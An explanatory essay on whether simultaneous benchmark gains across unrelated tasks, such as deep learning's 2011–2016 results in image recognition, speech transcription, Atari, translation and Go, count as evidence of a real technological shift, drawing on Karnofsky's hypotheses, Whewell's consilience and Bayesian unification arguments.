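# Simultaneous progress across unrelated tasks as evidence of a real technological shift

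## What is the claim, and what would count as an instance of it?

Simultaneous progress across unrelated tasks occurs when a new method appears and, within a few years, results improve on several problems that had little to do with each other. Some forecasters treat this pattern as evidence of a real change in what a technology can do, rather than a fashion among researchers or a lucky success on one problem. The usual example is deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, which between 2011 and 2016 improved how well machines recognised images, transcribed speech and played games.

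Holden Karnofsky published *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016, when Open Philanthropy, the American grantmaker he co-founded, was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. It distinguishes the things people do with their minds, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms a machine would need to do them, and describes two views of how many algorithms that would take. Many of the people Karnofsky had talked to assumed a great many. On this many-insights hypothesis, AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights, and breakthroughs that helped on many fronts at once would be rare or absent. A machine scientist might need one algorithm for reading the existing literature, a fundamentally different one for spotting important questions, and others for designing experiments and handling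 objects. Other people held the few-methods hypothesis, expecting a few widely applicable approaches to bring rapid progress on an enormous range of tasks. They tend to picture the brain as a small set of algorithms that it reuses with slight changes, while believers in many insights tend to picture a brain of complex and varied parts.

Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either hypothesis and with positions in between. Most past progress in AI seemed to him to have come from specialised approaches, but recent progress had begun to favour the few-methods hypothesis.

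The difference matters for forecasting because it determines how many discoveries are still needed. If every intellectual task needs its own discovery, then success with photographs doesn't predict success with memos, and the date at which machines can do most human work depends on whichever discovery takes longest. If a few methods are enough, one discovery speeds up progress on many tasks at once. Karnofsky thought it was a real possibility that one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, and this helped support his estimate of at least a 10% chance of such AI within twenty years.

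Concurrent gains, meaning improvements above the earlier trend on several tasks within the same few years, are evidence for the few-methods hypothesis. If each task needed its own insight, researchers would have to be lucky to find several insights at about the same time, and luckier still to find the same one each time. But the two hypotheses are extremes, and a method may work on some tasks and not others. Gains on three tasks show that a method covers those three, and it takes a further inference to conclude that it covers the next thirty.

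### Five conditions

Deep learning is a way of fitting predictive models to data. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) describes a network of artificial neurons in which each layer learns a more abstract representation of the data than the layer before it, and the last layer feeds into a prediction. In a network for photographs, early layers typically respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. The network learns these features from data, so programmers don't have to write them by hand, which is a large part of why the same procedure can be applied to sound as well as photographs.

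A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, which researchers use to compare systems over time. Switchboard, for example, is a collection of recorded telephone conversations that a system has to transcribe. The baseline is the older or simpler method that researchers compare a new one against. A discontinuity is a jump on one measure, expressed as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and then rises by 10 points in one year, the jump equals 10 ÷ 2 = 5 years of progress.

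The claim is that a method probably marks a real technological shift if it produces gains on unrelated tasks within the same few years, and if those gains are above the earlier trend and measured against a fair baseline.

The condition that the successes share a method is the easiest to fudge, because the label "AI" can group successes that have no common cause. Speech and image recognition meet the condition. Karnofsky reports that in 2011, speech recognition systems built on an older statistical technique (Gaussian mixture models) had an error rate of about 24% on Switchboard, while deep neural networks had one of about 16%. The image recognition system that beat its rivals in 2012 was also a deep neural network. Three of the most famous victories of machines over human champions don't meet the condition. Gradient Flow's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* describes Deep Blue (chess, 1997)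 as relying on exhaustive search, Watson (the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011) on rules, and AlphaGo (the board game Go, 2016) on pattern matching.

Tasks are unrelated if, before the new method, an observer could learn little about progress on one from progress on the other. Transcribing telephone calls and labelling photographs qualify, since they had largely separate research communities and used different data and hand-built techniques. By contrast, in late 2015 Deep Speech 2, a transcription system from the Chinese company Baidu, beat trained humans on three of four tests, but all four came from two collections of English read aloud, so the three wins are close to a single piece of evidence.

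Many cases fall between these. For years researchers have tested learning systems on a set of about fifty old Atari console games. Miles Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, explains that scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. The games reward different skills, but they share a screen format and a joystick, and researchers report them as a set, so they count as more than one unrelated task but well under fifty.

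The timing condition is needed because slow spread fits the many-insights hypothesis about as well as its rival. The gains in telephone speech in 2011 and photographs in 2012 count as concurrent. Convolutional networks, the kind of neural network that won the 2012 image contest, could already read handwritten digits with an error rate below 1% in 1998, but the fourteen years between that result and the contest leave room for many separate insights. No principle fixes the exact length of the window, though five years seems generous for a research group to learn a new method and publish with it. The window starts when the gains begin, not when the method is invented. Neural networks go back to the 1950s, but according to Klinger and colleagues, deep learning became feasible only with large labelled datasets from the web and powerful graphics processors.

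Most benchmarks improve in most years, so gains are good evidence of a technological shift only if they exceed the earlier trend. The 2012 image recognition result exceeded it. The error rate was 9.4 points lower than the year before, while a typical yearly drop was about 3 points, so the gain equaled roughly three years of progress at the earlier rate.

Go is a more doubtful case. AlphaGo satisfies the condition on method well enough, because its neural networks played better than all earlier programs even without the search through possible continuations on which those programs depended. It is less clear that AlphaGo broke from the trend. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. In a post from early 2016, Brundage judged that forecast to be one year off. Progress had slowed after the forecast, then picked up shortly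 before AlphaGo's victory as other programs adopted neural networks. Whether AlphaGo counts as a leap therefore depends a good deal on where the trend line starts.

Progress on Atari games can be measured with a fair comparison or an unfair one. In 2016 the best median score across the games, for a system with the same settings in every game, was about 150%. In 2017 a system called Ape-X reached 434%, within Brundage's forecast of 400 to 500%. But Ape-X used far more computing power and experience of each game than its predecessors. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist whom Brundage consulted, objected that such a comparison measures researchers' resources more than progress in the technology. Rainbow, a system with resources comparable to those of the 2016 papers, reached 223%. The rise from 150% to 223% is a reasonable estimate of what better methods contributed, and is about a quarter of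 the rise to 434%.

Brundage asked for the same correction in Go. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, and he could not find an earlier Go program that used comparable hardware. He also wanted observers to adjust for data and effort before drawing conclusions about the algorithms.

### A shift in what?

If a case meets all five criteria, an observer might conclude that the method works, that it will change the economy, or that it leads to general intelligence. These conclusions need very different amounts of further argument.

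The most modest of these claims is that the method works, and the history of AI makes it worth establishing. The field has gone through AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell sharply after a boom. CASBS's *AI Level Set*, a briefing from a research centre at Stanford, places them in the 1980s and 1990s and connects them with rule-based systems that were rigid, depended on knowledge bases that were hard to build, and served only specialised domains. Concurrent gains bear directly on whether a new method will fail as those systems did, because each gain is a case of the method working somewhere new.

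A method that works widely may also cause a paradigm shift, a change in the basic methods and problems of a field after which most of its practitioners work in the new way. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn introduced the idea in his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm in Kuhn's sense supplies scientists with puzzles and the tools to solve them. When it keeps failing on particularly worrying puzzles, scientists lose confidence in it, and a revolution follows if a rival replaces it. Dosi's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982) applied the idea to engineering, where a paradigm is a pattern for solving selected technological problems, based on selected scientific principles and materials.

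Practitioners were certainly adopting deep learning. Klinger and colleagues sorted more than 130,000 papers, mostly in computer science, by topic and found that the share on deep learning rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, with increases in virtually every branch of the subject. But researchers also crowd into methods that are merely fashionable, so one needs benchmark results, not just counts of papers, to distinguish a real shift from a fashion.

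Whether a method will change the economy is a separate question. Economists call a technology "general purpose" if it spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and makes it easier to invent new products and processes in the sectors that adopt it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the concept in 1995, and the steam engine and the electric motor are standard examples. Klinger and colleagues adapted it into three tests for deep learning: rapid growth in the number of papers, spread into new fields, and influence in those fields as measured by citations. Deep learning passed all three, but the fields were branches of computer science, and Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that citations may reflect attention more than impact.

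Factories and offices are harder to convert to a new technology than research groups. American factories began to benefit from electric power only when they rearranged their floors around small electric motors, decades after electricity arrived. Firms may also hold off because a fast-changing technology is difficult to plan around. Broad gains on benchmarks can therefore come long before any gain in productivity. This is a plausible explanation of disappointing productivity figures, but it is hard to disprove because it doesn't specify when the gains should appear.

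The conclusion that breadth leads to general intelligence, a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can, depends on the ambiguous word "general". It can describe a method that people use to build separate systems for many tasks, or one trained system that performs many tasks itself, as a chatbot does when it translates a letter and then corrects a computer program. The Atari results showed a general method. As Brundage explains, researchers copied one untrained system and trained each copy separately on a different game, so a copy that had mastered one game had learned nothing about the others. A headline about AI that plays fifty games can wrongly suggest that one trained system plays them all.

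In his 2016 post on AlphaGo, Brundage wrote that progress so far had mostly demonstrated "general approaches for building narrow systems" and not "general approaches for building general systems", and that success at the first did not entail much progress towards the second. Among the missing elements he named was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it has learned on one task to do another. Concurrent gains like those of 2012 to 2016 are evidence of a general method. Inferring progress towards a general system requires an extra premise, for instance that the same method will also learn to transfer, and gains on more tasks do not supply that premise. The O'Reilly essay that contrasted AlphaGo with Watson and Deep Blue contains a blunter version of the objection, that "a pile of narrow intelligences will never add up to a general intelligence", because what matters is how abilities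 work together, not how many there are.

The pile could still be harmful or important. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes a future in which broad capability comes from a comprehensive range of AI services, including services that develop new ones, rather than from a single general agent. Karnofsky defined the AI he was worried about by its effects, so systems that outperform humans in only a few important domains could qualify. On either view, a general method might be enough. Much would then depend on the transfer cost, meaning the expert work and money needed to apply the method to one more task. For another Atari game, that was roughly one training run. For Go, it was a team of 15 to 20 people, including some specialists in computer Go.

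## Why should gains on unrelated tasks count for more than one large gain?

A large gain on one task fits both hypotheses Karnofsky described. Even if AI advances through many specialised insights, some will be big. Deep Blue's exhaustive search, for example, was enough to beat a human champion at chess. The size of a gain is good evidence that the method works on that task but poor evidence about other tasks, because a specialised insight and a general method could produce equally large jumps. Only a gain on a second task of a different kind helps distinguish the hypotheses, because it would take another lucky insight if the many-insights hypothesis were true.

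Philosophers of science have long made the same argument about theories. In 1840 William Whewell called it the "consilience of inductions". A theory gains credit when it explains classes of facts other than those its author set out to explain. Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, describes consilience as one of Whewell's four tests of a theory, and a much harder one than fitting the known facts or predicting more facts of the same kind. The theory also has to pass it without further adjustment. Whewell's model case was Newton's law of gravitation, which explained Kepler's third law, relating the planets' distances to the times of their orbits, and then also explained Kepler's first and second laws, although nobody had seen a connection between them. Whewell compared such a success to two people working separately on two coded messages and arriving at the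 same key.

Whewell went too far in treating consilience as proof. He believed that no false theory had ever achieved it, but Coko points out that Whewell's best examples, Newton's gravitation and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true. Forecasters need only the weaker claim that success in different areas makes a hypothesis more probable.

Niiniluoto (2016), in *Unification and Confirmation*, proves a version of the weaker claim. Suppose a theory implies two unconnected phenomena, and observers have already seen one of them many times. They expect to see it again whether or not the theory is true, so another sighting adds little support. Seeing the other one for the first time adds more, provided the two were about equally probable at the start. For the same reason, Deep Speech 2's wins on English read aloud together counted for little more than a single win.

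### How separate pieces of evidence add up

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), put the argument into a formula. He works in the Bayesian framework, which represents a person's confidence in a hypothesis as a probability. The prior is the probability before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Myrvold measures the support that evidence e gives to hypothesis h as the logarithm, to base 2, of the posterior divided by the prior. One unit of support, a bit, therefore means that the probability of h has doubled. For two pieces of evidence, Bayes' theorem gives:

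support for h from e₁ and e₂ together = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U

The last term, U, measures how much h unifies the evidence. It equals the information that e₁ and e₂ give about each other if h is true, minus the information they give about each other when the truth of h is unknown. This information is log₂[P(e₁ and e₂) ÷ (P(e₁) × P(e₂))], which is zero when e₁ and e₂ are independent and positive when one makes the other more probable.

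*On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) isolates the unification term with a coin example. Someone receives two reports of ten coin flips, and the two sequences of heads and tails are identical. Either both reports describe the same ten flips of one fair coin, or they describe two fair coins. Neither report alone favours either explanation, since any particular sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under both. But if there was only one coin, the second report must match the first. Together, the reports favour the single coin by a factor of 1,024, or ten bits, and all ten come from the unification term.

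Mars provides a real example from astronomy. It takes 1.88 years to travel once around the sky, and about every 2.14 years it appears to stop and move backwards. In Copernicus's system, the backward motion happens when the Earth overtakes Mars, so the second number can be calculated from the first. In a simple Earth-centred system, each planet moves on its own extra circle, which could have had any speed, so the match between the numbers is luck. Myrvold concludes that the match supports Copernicus, and that this conclusion doesn't require assuming beforehand that nature is simple.

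A second version of the formula compares a hypothesis h with its rivals. It replaces U with the information that the pieces of evidence give about each other if h is true, minus the information they give about each other if h is false. A hypothesis therefore gets no extra credit for connecting facts that its rivals connect just as well, and it loses credit if its rivals connect those facts better.

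### Does it matter that the gains have one origin?

According to Myrvold, attributing many successes to one cause does not in itself count in a hypothesis's favour. He adds a third explanation of the matching reports, that there were two coins and their results happened to agree. On this explanation too, the first report determines the second, so the evidence multiplies its probability by the same 1,024. It still ends up no more credible than the plain two-coin explanation, because the coincidence it assumes made it 1,024 times less probable before the reports arrived.

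Marc Lange argued the opposite in 2004, using Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in discrete packets. A rival could hold that light doesn't come in packets but, by coincidence, behaves as if it did. Both hypotheses connect the observations equally well, but Lange thinks the observations support Einstein's more. Myrvold replies that the rival hypothesis's low prior is enough to explain why nobody takes it seriously. Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, also rejects Lange's claim, but thinks Myrvold's account leaves something out, which he shows with a medical example from Lange.

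A patient has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash on the face. Lupus causes both. The patient might instead have both flu, which can cause the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, a separate disease that can cause the rash. Once a doctor knows that the patient has lupus, the rash gives no more information about the pleuritis, so the unification term does not favour lupus. If each disease explains its symptom equally well, lupus is favoured only because its prior is higher. For example, if each of the three diseases had a probability of 1 in 100, lupus would start at 1 in 100, while the combination of two unconnected diseases would start at 1 in 10,000.

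The lupus case is the philosophers' example closest to concurrent gains. Explaining five gains by one general method takes a single assumption, while explaining them by five separate insights within the same few years takes five assumptions, whose probabilities have to be multiplied. Myrvold and Blanchard add that a common origin isn't always the more probable explanation. If lupus were rare enough and the other two diseases common enough, a doctor should diagnose the two diseases. Similarly, five separate insights are not much of a coincidence in a field that produces good ideas on every task every few years.

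Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, think that Myrvold counts too little as evidence. He considers only facts that a theory could predict, but they also count the fact that anyone managed to construct a unified theory at all. If scientists had good reason to doubt that one theory could fit all the data, finding one suggests that the truth is unified. In their toy example, a unified theory has a probability of 18% if everyone expected that one could be built. The probability rises to 66% if there was only a 10% chance that a unified theory would fit the data without being true.

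However, the surprise has to be well founded. Conspiracy theories connect many facts, but their methods are flexible enough to connect almost any facts, so making these connections is not evidence that the theories are true. Castellani and colleagues see a milder form of this problem in prehistory. Some scholars tied the spread of the Indo-European languages to the spread of farming, and others tied it to horse riding. Each account was attractive because it linked two large puzzles, but the data were loose enough that a careful scholar could expect to find some such account. Genetic evidence has since made both accounts more doubtful.

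Their condition applies to technology better than the rest of the debate does. One method's success on five tasks is less impressive if people could easily have made it succeed on them without the method being general.

### Where a method differs from a theory

In principle, one solid fact that contradicts a theory refutes it, but a method that fails on a sixth task is still useful on the other five. The hypothesis that corresponds to Newton's law is therefore about the degree of the method's coverage, meaning the share of tasks on which it brings gains.

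Treating coverage as a matter of degree also lets an observer reason from the tasks that have improved to those nobody has tried. Suppose the observer starts by thinking every coverage from 0 to 100% equally probable. The chance of a gain on the first task is then 1/2. After one success, the chance on the next task rises to 2/3. Each gain therefore makes the others more probable, which is what Myrvold's extra term measures. After five successes out of five, the chance on the next task is 6/7, or about 86%, but the chance that the method will work on all of the next thirty is only 1/6. Even these figures assume that the five tasks were a fair sample of the others, and researchers usually begin where they expect a method to work.

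Methods also fall short of Whewell's demand that a theory should explain new facts without adjustment. Researchers who apply deep learning to speech and photographs train the two networks on different data and often give them different structures. The results don't have to agree either. The physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms exist because thirteen different phenomena all gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. No number a network learns from speech has to match one learned from photographs, so success at both tasks shows only that the same method works on both, not that two teams found the same answer, as Whewell's codebreakers did.

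Flexibility is a large part of what people want from a general method, even though it is a fault in a theory. A conspiracy theorist can fit the story to the facts after seeing them, but a well-run benchmark scores a system on examples that were not in its training data, so the ability to fit anything does not by itself produce a high score. However, if a team of specialists reworks the method for each new task, their insights may account for much of the gain, and the many-insights hypothesis could be true even though every paper carries the label "deep learning". AlphaGo needed a team of specialists, so in this respect it is weaker evidence of generality than one more Atari game.

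### An illustrative calculation

In this made-up example, a new method appears and results on five tasks all rise above their earlier trends. Each task had a 60% chance of such a gain if the method is general, and a 10% chance if the gains are a coincidence. Before seeing the results, an observer thought there was a 5% chance that the method was general and a 95% chance of coincidence.

Five gains have a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 0.078, if the method is general and 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, if they are a coincidence. They are therefore 7,776 times as probable if the method is general, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by this ratio gives odds of about 409 to 1, which raises the probability that the method is general from 5% to 99.8%. A single gain would have raised it only to 24%. A larger single gain would not help if a specialised insight could have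 produced a jump of the same size.

Myrvold's extra term is zero here because the gains are independent under each hypothesis. The evidence builds up one task at a time, like the symptoms of lupus. It matters whether the tasks are unrelated because multiplying five 0.1s together is correct only if a lucky gain on one task doesn't change the chances of a lucky gain on the others. If the five scores always move together, they count as one observation, and the answer is 24% again.

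The result also depends on how often tasks improve anyway. In a busy period, when each task has a 0.4 chance of a gain without any general method, five gains raise the probability from 5% to only 29%. With the original numbers, each task that does not improve multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, so eleven failures cancel five successes. An observer who hears only about the successes will be far too confident.

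The argument so far has considered coincidence as the only alternative to a real shift, but John Stuart Mill's objection to Whewell suggests another. As Coko recounts, Mill argued that a theory's success with new facts does not exclude a different theory that fits them equally well. If an inscription had been written to make sense in two ways, a wrong reading of the visible letters would also predict the hidden ones. For concurrent gains, the other explanation is a shared cause, such as cheaper computing that would have raised the scores of older methods as well.

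Suppose the observer gives a shared cause a prior of 10%, leaves the general method at 5% and lowers coincidence to 85%. Under a shared cause, each task has a 0.5 chance of a gain. After five gains, the probability of the general method is only 55%. Nearly all of the rest goes to the shared cause, and coincidence falls to about 0.1%.

| Tasks, all improved | General method, if coincidence is the only rival | General method, if a shared cause is also possible |
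|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 18% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Gains on more tasks quickly make coincidence unlikely, but they are only weak evidence against another shared cause. Each additional gain multiplies the odds favoring a real shift over coincidence by 6, but the odds favoring it over the other shared cause by only 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. If that cause also gave each task a 0.6 chance of a gain, even a thousand gains would not change those odds.

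The second version of Myrvold's formula shows why the support fell. Taken separately, the five gains are worth about 10.4 bits in favour of the general method. But the alternatives to that method now include a shared cause, which a few improvements make more probable and which in turn makes further improvements more probable. The unification term is therefore negative, at about −5.8 bits, leaving 4.6 bits. Breadth has lost more than half its value as evidence, even though the tasks are as different from one another as before.

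A single well-chosen test is stronger evidence than gains on several more tasks. Suppose researchers give the old method the same computing power as the new one, and the old method does not improve. Assume this result has a probability of 0.8 if the new method is general and 0.1 if cheaper computing explains the gains. The result then multiplies the odds that the method is general by 8, raising the probability from 55% to about 91%. It would take eleven or twelve more gains on unrelated tasks to raise it as much.

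The result still depends on the starting probability. An observer who began at 1% instead of 5%, with the shared cause still at 10%, would reach about 20% after the five gains and 66% after the test. The test is also evidence only against the cause it was designed to check. If the scores had risen because benchmark answers had leaked into the training data, the old method could fail to improve with more computing power even though the new one was not general.

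## What improved between 2012 and 2016, and by how much?

The case for deep learning as a general method usually rests on six results from 2012 to 2016: labelling photographs, transcribing telephone calls, predicting the effects of drug molecules, playing Atari games, translating text and playing Go. The scores are easy to find, but the improvements are harder to judge because several of the tasks had almost no earlier trend for comparison.

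### Photographs

From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to label pictures from ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people had sorted into categories. The contest used about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so a program could give five answers for each picture and was wrong only if none of them matched its one label. The score was the percentage of test pictures a program got wrong.

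The winning error rates in the ImageNet challenge were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners used numerical descriptions of edges and textures that specialists had designed by hand. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, that got 16.4% wrong. The runner-up, which still used hand-designed descriptions, got 26.2% wrong. Both teams had the same training pictures and the same test, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) reports a margin of error of less than half a point on each score. The 15.3% often quoted for AlexNet comes from a version trained on extra pictures, so 16.4% is the fairer number.

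*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by the winning team of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers that took raw pixel colours as input. The first five layers were convolutional, which means that each slid the same small filters across the whole picture. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. To stop the network from memorising its training pictures, the team added shifted and mirrored copies of them and, at each training step, switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the layers.

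Most entrants changed to the same kind of network the following year. The best error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. He, Zhang and colleagues won the 2015 contest with 3.57%, using networks up to 152 layers deep (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015). People get about 5% wrong, though that figure is based on a single person, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). The organisers retired the task in 2017, by which time the winning error was 2.25% (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

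### How many years was AlexNet worth?

As part of a wider study of sudden jumps in technology, the research group AI Impacts estimated how many years of earlier progress AlexNet's gain represented. The best error fell by 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and by 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 9.4 ÷ 2.4 = 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet came about 2.9 years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* counts only this surplus and rounds it to three years.

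Raw error is a doubtful measure of progress, because cutting it from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore tried two other scales, one logarithmic and one reciprocal. On the logarithmic scale, progress is steady if the error shrinks by the same proportion each year. The reciprocal scale uses 1 divided by the error, which is the average number of pictures a program labels per mistake, and progress is steady if that number grows by the same amount each year.

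| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years the second gain would have taken | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of error, in halvings | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Pictures per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

These are the jumps of three, four and six years that AI Impacts reports. None of the three scales is obviously right. There were only two earlier contests, so the trend consists of a single interval, and AI Impacts calls the trend's shape "entirely ambiguous".

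The estimate of how early AlexNet came depends much more on which results are used to set the trend for older methods, where there is more than one reasonable choice, than on the choice of scale. A team from Xerox came second in 2010 with an error of 33.6% and won in 2011 with 25.8%, an improvement of 7.8 points in a year. If the older methods had kept up that pace, they would have matched AlexNet only about ten weeks later. But they stalled, and the lowest error among them fell only from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or about 1 point a year. At that rate, closing AlexNet's 9.8-point lead over the 2012 runner-up would have taken almost ten years.

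The organisers also changed the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012, so the three winning scores come from somewhat different tests. Krizhevsky and colleagues avoided this problem by running their network on the 2010 test as well. It got 17.0% wrong, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best result published since. If those results are also a year apart, the jump is about 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years on the three scales, a little smaller than before.

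The comparison with the 2012 runner-up is the best reason to believe that the method made a large difference, and it doesn't depend on a trend. The faster progress after AlexNet is also good evidence. From 2012 to 2015 the winning error halved about every 16 months. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, halving it would have taken nearly eight years. A formula that measures only the jump in 2012 leaves out this change of pace.

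### Telephone speech

Speech recognition has a much longer record, which complicates the deep learning story because error rates were falling well before 2012. The usual measure is the percentage of words a system gets wrong. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, report that this rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 for telephone conversations, and was 15.2% in 2004 on a different set of recordings.

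Researchers at Microsoft reported the breakthrough in 2011. Speech systems of the time used one statistical model to match short slices of sound to the sounds of speech, and others to string those sounds into words. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) replaced the sound-matching model with a deep neural network and kept the general framework. On one set of telephone recordings, the error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a cut of about a third, as in the result Karnofsky cited.

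The 2011 comparison of the two methods was fair, but neither system set a record. Both were simple systems that processed each recording once and did not adapt to individual speakers. IBM's best system of 2004, built with the old method and years of refinements, had already reached a word error rate of 15.2%, probably on harder recordings, since a network that IBM tested in 2017 got 8.0% of the words wrong on Switchboard but 11.0% on the recordings from 2004. A graph of the best scores would therefore show several years of slow progress and then rapid improvement, rather than a clear leap in 2011. Deep networks first let much simpler systems reach 12 to 14% on Switchboard and then, in 2015, took IBM to 8.0%.

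In May 2015, IBM's researchers wrote that machines could match human accuracy within a decade. Only 17 months later, in October 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues reported an error rate of 5.8%, against 5.9% for professional transcribers, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). They measured the human rate by adding the test recordings to the transcribers' ordinary weekly work without telling them.

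*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes how IBM repeated the human test more carefully, with three transcribers working separately and a fourth checking their work. The best transcriber got 5.1% of the words wrong, while IBM's newest system got 5.5% wrong. On calls between friends and relatives, which are more casual, the error rates were 6.8% and 10.3%. The Switchboard test also favors machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training recordings. Microsoft's claim of parity was therefore premature, although the error rate had fallen by well over half since 2011.

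### Molecules, arcade games and translation

In 2012 the drug company Merck held a public contest to predict how strongly molecules would act on 15 biological targets. A team led by George Dahl, one of Hinton's students, won with predictions roughly 15% more accurate than those of Merck's own method. This is one of the more striking results on the list, since molecules have little in common with photographs or speech, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret. Chemists' software had already turned each molecule into a list of features, so the network didn't have to learn them from raw data. The winning entry also averaged neural networks with other kinds of model, and the contest took place only once, so there is no earlier trend to compare the gain with.

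The London company DeepMind trained convolutional networks to play Atari games using Q-learning, a 1989 technique for learning which actions lead to later rewards. The networks received only the screen image and the score. In 2013 DeepMind tested the approach on seven games and beat earlier learning programs on six and a skilled human player on three. By 2015 it had tested the approach on 49 games, beating earlier learning programs on 43 and reaching at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29.

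DeepMind's system varied widely in how well it played different games. On the scale where the tester scores 100%, it reached about 1,300% on *Breakout*, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks, but 0% on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points. Researchers had adopted the games as a benchmark only around 2012, so there were earlier programs to beat but hardly a trend in scores to compare it with.

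Translation improved less suddenly. Researchers usually score it with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's words and short phrases overlap with those of a human translation. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people who created AlexNet, and two colleagues at Google trained a neural network to translate English sentences into French. It scored 34.8, compared with 33.3 for an older kind of system that translates phrase by phrase. The best phrase-based system at the time still did better, scoring 37.0 on the same test.

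Google's much larger network of September 2016 did beat it, scoring 40.4 from English into French. From English into German it scored 26.3, against 20.7 for a phrase-based system. Google also asked bilingual people to rate translations from its old system, its new one and human translators. The new system closed 58% to 87% of the gap between the old system and the humans, depending on the languages. These are large gains over two years on a fair comparison. It is harder to tell whether they are above trend, because translation contests use new texts each year and BLEU scores on different texts aren't comparable.

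### Go

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play. In the years before DeepMind's AlphaGo, the best programs could beat professionals only with a head start of about four stones. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none without a head start. It also won 99.8% of its games against other programs. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

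In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls AlphaGo's victory as coming a decade before many experts had thought possible. But Yamashita's extrapolation had been off by only about a year, so those experts may not have looked at the trend. Facebook's Darkforest, which also used a deep network, had improved by two or three amateur grades in a few months before the match with Fan Hui became public. Its improvement makes it more likely that neural networks helped, and less likely that AlphaGo was an isolated leap.

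Brundage wanted observers to correct for differences in hardware, which were large. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, includes games played on dual-core laptops in 2014, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui.

### What the systems had in common

All six results came from networks with several layers that learned in much the same way. The network makes a prediction, the training program measures the error, and a standard procedure calculates how to change each connection to reduce that error slightly. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

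Researchers also reused some designs across tasks. The Microsoft system that approached human accuracy in transcribing telephone calls included two networks invented for photographs, one of which had won the 2015 ImageNet contest. IBM used the winning design too, but had to alter it slightly. In a picture, researchers can pad the edges with blank pixels to keep every layer the same size. Padding a sound recording in time would have made it impractical to process long stretches of speech at once, so IBM trimmed some of the signals inside the network instead. This reuse is good evidence for the few-methods hypothesis, because an idea developed for photographs also helped with sound after little further work.

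Much of each system was still new, including the form of its input and output. Microsoft's transcriber combined several networks for sound with others that estimated which words were likely to follow one another, and Xiong and colleagues credit its success to careful engineering of long-known network types. AlphaGo needed to search through possible moves. Only the Atari results came close to a single method that researchers could reuse without changes, since DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games.

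### Constantin's review of the trends

In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin collected scores for a range of tasks, plotted them over time, and asked whether performance had risen above its earlier trend once researchers began using deep learning.

She found clear jumps in two areas, image recognition in 2012 and speech recognition in 2011. Speech recognition had been levelling off on conversations before its jump, although her graphs for it did not separate simple systems from the heavily refined ones that held the record.

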